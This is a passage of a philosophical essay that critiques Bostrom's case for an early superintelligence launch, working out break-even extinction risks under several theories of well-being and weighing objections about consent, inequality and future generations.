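| Connection fades by 3% a year | 18 | 33 | 44% |
| Years after 70 count for nothing (a 30-year-old) | 36 | 39 | 9% |
| Desire-based account, for someone with little wish to live for centuries | 10 | 11 | 9% |
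| Epicurean view | 0 | 0 | No limit, if death is painless |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) puts the typical median forecast of human extinction from superintelligence at around 5%. It also cites data from over 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as permanent loss of human control. Someone who accepts the 5% figure would launch on every row of the table if the only alternative were never to launch. Someone almost certain of disaster would refuse on nearly every row, so the choice of account matters most to people whose estimates lie in between.

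### When distant years count for less

The second and third rows apply McMahan's time-relative interest account. Suppose that a person's connection to her future self fades at a steady rate *d*, and that her yearly risk of death is *m*. A distant year is worth something to her now only if she lives to see it, and then only in proportion to the connection that remains. Her chance of being alive and her connection both shrink exponentially, so we can add the two rates. Her whole future is then worth:

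*1 ÷ (m + d) full years*

With *d* at 1%, this gives 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.01), or about 29 years, without a launch, and 1 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.01), or about 93 years, after a successful one. The gain is then about twice the loss, instead of 34 times.

The arithmetic is the same as for an economist's discount rate, so 3% gives 44% in both cases, but the reasons for discounting are different. Someone may think it irrational to care less about a pleasure just because it is far off, and still think she has less at stake in a pleasure that will go to a future self with few of her present memories or aims.

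Nobody has measured *d*, and the weight of later years may not fall at a steady rate. If every year counted in full for the next 137 years and later years counted for nothing, the break-even risk would be about 70%. The 137-year cutoff is the limit of Methuselah's plans in Lewis's example.

The rate might also change after a launch. If people used new technology to alter their minds, their connection to their present selves could fade faster. With a rate of 1% before the launch and 3% after it, the break-even risk drops to about 12%. If the later rate were above 3.4%, the longer life would be worth less to a person now than an ordinary life. But better memory could slow the fading, and people could refuse the alterations.

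The choice of account makes much less difference to how long to wait. In the earlier case, the risk is 50% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year. The best wait is then 9.4 years if every year counts in full, about 10 if connection fades by 1% a year, and 11.3 if it fades by 3%. Bradley and McMahan could therefore give almost the same advice about a risk that is falling quickly, even if they disagree sharply about one that nobody can reduce.

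### Is a life full at seventy?

A more radical way to discount the future is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before about seventy is unfortunate, but that living much longer than that does not make anyone significantly better off. MacLean's view of longevity is similar.

Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before she turns 70. After a successful launch, she could expect about 39.4. If years after 70 count for nothing, the launch gains her only 3.4 years, and she should refuse any risk above 3.4 ÷ 39.4, or about 9%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 54%.

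The low figure depends on giving years after 70 no value. If each of those years counted for 1% of an earlier one, her break-even risk would be about 32%, and if each counted for 10%, it would be about 79%. A person who says that extra centuries would add "little" therefore has to say how little. Williams's worry about boredom has even less effect on the break-even risk, because it concerns much later years. Someone who would enjoy another 300 years and nothing afterwards would still break even at a risk of about 85%.

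Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the things that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness, pain and poor prospects. People may reasonably want few extra years in that condition, but they might still want many extra years of youthful health among friends who could also expect to live long.

He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

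The argument about illness seems right, and the study is good evidence that life does not lose its value at seventy. It is weaker evidence about the value of living to 1,000, since the patients were thinking about months. Someone could also hold the "fair innings" view from medical ethics, that people who have not yet had a normal lifespan should get priority for treatment. This view is about fairness and does not depend on how much old people enjoy life. Bostrom points out that it sets no fixed limit on how much life is worth having. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would presumably increase too.

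### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

The best time to launch varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 13 years. A healthy 20-year-old could wait even longer, because she is very unlikely to die in the next decade.

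Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, which gives priority to the worse off, would bring the best launch date forward. People who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and the ill may not live to see a later, safer launch. Populations in poor countries are younger, but Bostrom notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

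The argument depends partly on who counts as badly off. The old have a stronger claim if the misfortune is having few years left, while the young do if it is having lived only a few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a hospital with one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old's claim does not seem stronger just because he has lived for less time. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of each life. In rich countries, that would also favour the old over most younger people, because an 80-year-old has missed the medical progress that will probably lengthen the lives of those born later.

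These comparisons describe how long people would live without superintelligence, but a failed launch would change who is worst off. A child it killed at five would have had a far shorter life than anyone who dies of old age. A prioritarian who looks at how people's lives turn out should give that death great weight, which is a reason for caution. So how far priority for the worse off favours an early launch depends on whether we apply it to people's prospects now or to the lives they end up having.

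### Epicureans, and wishes for other people

On the Epicurean view, a failed launch that killed everyone painlessly would not be bad for its victims. The extra centuries of life after a successful launch would not benefit people by postponing death either. But a successful launch could still spare people pain and illness while they are alive, so as far as their own interests go, even a tiny chance of that would justify any risk of a painless death.

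An Epicurean can still object to the launch, as she can to Smart's painless weapon, but not on the grounds that its victims would lose anything. This seems a serious disadvantage of her view, since the loss of their lives is the most obvious reason to object.

On a desire-based account, the break-even risk depends on what people want. A woman might want to finish her work, see her children grow up and know that the world will go on after her. She might also want to live for centuries, but only a tenth as much as she wants all the rest. A failed launch would thwart desires worth 10 points, and a successful one would satisfy her desire for a longer life, worth 1 point, so she breaks even at 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A man of 40 with an incurable cancer might want the same things but break even at a higher risk, because he can have few of them unless someone finds a cure soon.

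Bostrom considers people's concern for each other. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more time to wait, while they might want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks these wishes may add up to "roughly a wash".

One reader on LessWrong objected that people also want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people already find most technology mysterious. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. That omission is significant on a desire-based account, because love for grandparents may offset love for grandchildren, but there is no obvious desire to offset the wish that humanity should survive.

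### Häggström on preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects more broadly to whose values the calculation reflects, saying that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and ignores their other preferences. He expects that an average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

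A defender of the calculation might reply that people are confused about what they really want. Haggstrom calls this reply paternalistic. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he objects to giving people a chance of a very long life when doing so carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

Haggstrom offers no survey to support his guess that the average person would reject the gamble. Even if he is right, she might reject it only because she doubts superintelligence would let her live to 1,000, which would not mean she disagrees with Bostrom about the value of a long life. But Haggstrom is surely right that we cannot infer people's preferences from their life expectancy. Bostrom's adjustment for diminishing returns accounts for some reluctance to gamble, but not for the other things people care about.

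His second objection is that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, which he finds shockingly elitist. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and even he thinks that may be too much to ask.

On LessWrong, a reader similarly complained that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a social planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does decide, and that an analysis of the risks can help her. We can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. He added that the process that decides the matter will probably not be the most legitimate one.

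This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Haggstrom's demand. A heart patient risks only her own life, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. Requiring majority consent would not fully solve this problem. If the majority agreed, the minority would still face the risk, and if the majority refused, some dying patients would go without a treatment they would gladly gamble on. Imposing a risk on someone is usually harder to justify than refusing to run one on her behalf, so the people exposed against their will may have the stronger complaint.

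### Many deaths for a few long lives

The LessWrong reader who found the error in Bostrom's table compared two deals. In the first, a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. In the second, the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each. The average number of years is the same in both, and most people would find the second deal horrifying. Yet the first seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the survivors in the second could have children.

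Bostrom said that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable, and he gave two reasons for treating the deals differently. Killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good or bad. The second deal also leaves some people with enormously long lives and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equality of outcomes.

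Both reasons have some force. We let people drive although we know some of them will kill pedestrians, and nobody thinks this is like choosing the pedestrians and shooting them. But launching a superintelligence is also something people do, and a death risk of tens of per cent is far higher than the risk from a passing car. The reader also pointed out that the problem remains in models that allow waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

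Another reader asked why everyone should expect to get the treatment. If only half of people got it and the rest lived as long as they do now, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 94%. If one person in a hundred got it, the break-even risk would be about 25%, and if only 3,000 billionaires got it, about one in 80,000. So a high risk can still be worth accepting when access is quite unequal, but not when almost nobody benefits.

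Several readers worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. The deprivation account can include these, because a future can be bad enough that a person would be better off dead. If one failed launch in ten left people alive for 1,400 years, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the break-even risk would be about 88%. If half of failed launches did so, it would be about 65%.

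### Living longer without superintelligence

The calculations so far assume that without a launch, people will age and die as they do now. One reader complained that Bostrom models progress in AI safety in detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medical research will stop ageing. Bostrom does work out what would follow if death rates fell, but not how likely that is.

To add that chance to the simple model, suppose that, without superintelligence, each person has some probability of getting a treatment that lets her live for 1,400 years. If the probability is 10%, people can expect 176 years on average, and the break-even risk is about 87%. If it is 50%, they can expect 720 years, and the break-even risk is about 49%. Each percentage point added to the probability of treatment lowers the break-even risk by about one point. A higher probability also makes waiting safer, provided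 the treatment arrives soon enough.

Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks this progress has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which gives developers another reason to pause late instead of early. Other readers suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody signs up. He also warned that a nuclear war or engineered pandemic could strike during a long wait. If people could become safe both individually and collectively, he thinks the interests of existing people would favour a much slower pace.

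This reply does not supply the missing probability, but it shows that someone who wants a long delay would have to establish that most people now alive could get through it safely.

### People who do not exist yet

The largest omission is everyone who might live later. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's statement that he considers only existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it as the result of an assumption. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later work, since that work may never appear. In his LessWrong preface, Bostrom partly concedes the point. He had planned to cover existential risk too, but left it out to avoid making the paper even longer, and he says the further work "might never get done".

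Another critic on LessWrong thought that, by the same standard, earlier generations should have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality. That exaggerates a little, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,400 years is worth only 1.4 years on average. But if a medieval alchemist had offered a 5% chance of 1,400 years and a 95% chance that everyone died, people with 40 years left would have gained on average by accepting. The standard would have given no weight to the loss of everyone born since, which few people now alive will find easy to accept.

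Putting existing people first does not require indifference to everyone else. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* argues that we can reliably predict only short-term effects. It concludes that we should be very reluctant to impose great and definite harms on people alive today for speculative benefits, some of them billions of years away. On LessWrong, a defender of Bostrom's paper added that a pause would harm the readers' own parents, among others. He objected to giving everyone now alive almost no weight because the number of possible future people is so large, and argued that most people care far more about their living relatives than about remote descendants.

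Uncertainty about the distant future is a good reason to distrust most plans for improving it. Preventing extinction is a partial exception, because we know that if everyone dies, nobody will be born afterwards. But we do not know whether a particular pause would make extinction less likely, or how good the lost future would have been. The defender's point about relatives is also plausible, though people can care more about their parents than about strangers in the year 3000 and still care about both.

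The reader who compared the two deals tried to work out what a modest concern for future generations would change, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people is after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait about 11 years, by which time the risk of extinction would have fallen from about 19% to about 6%.
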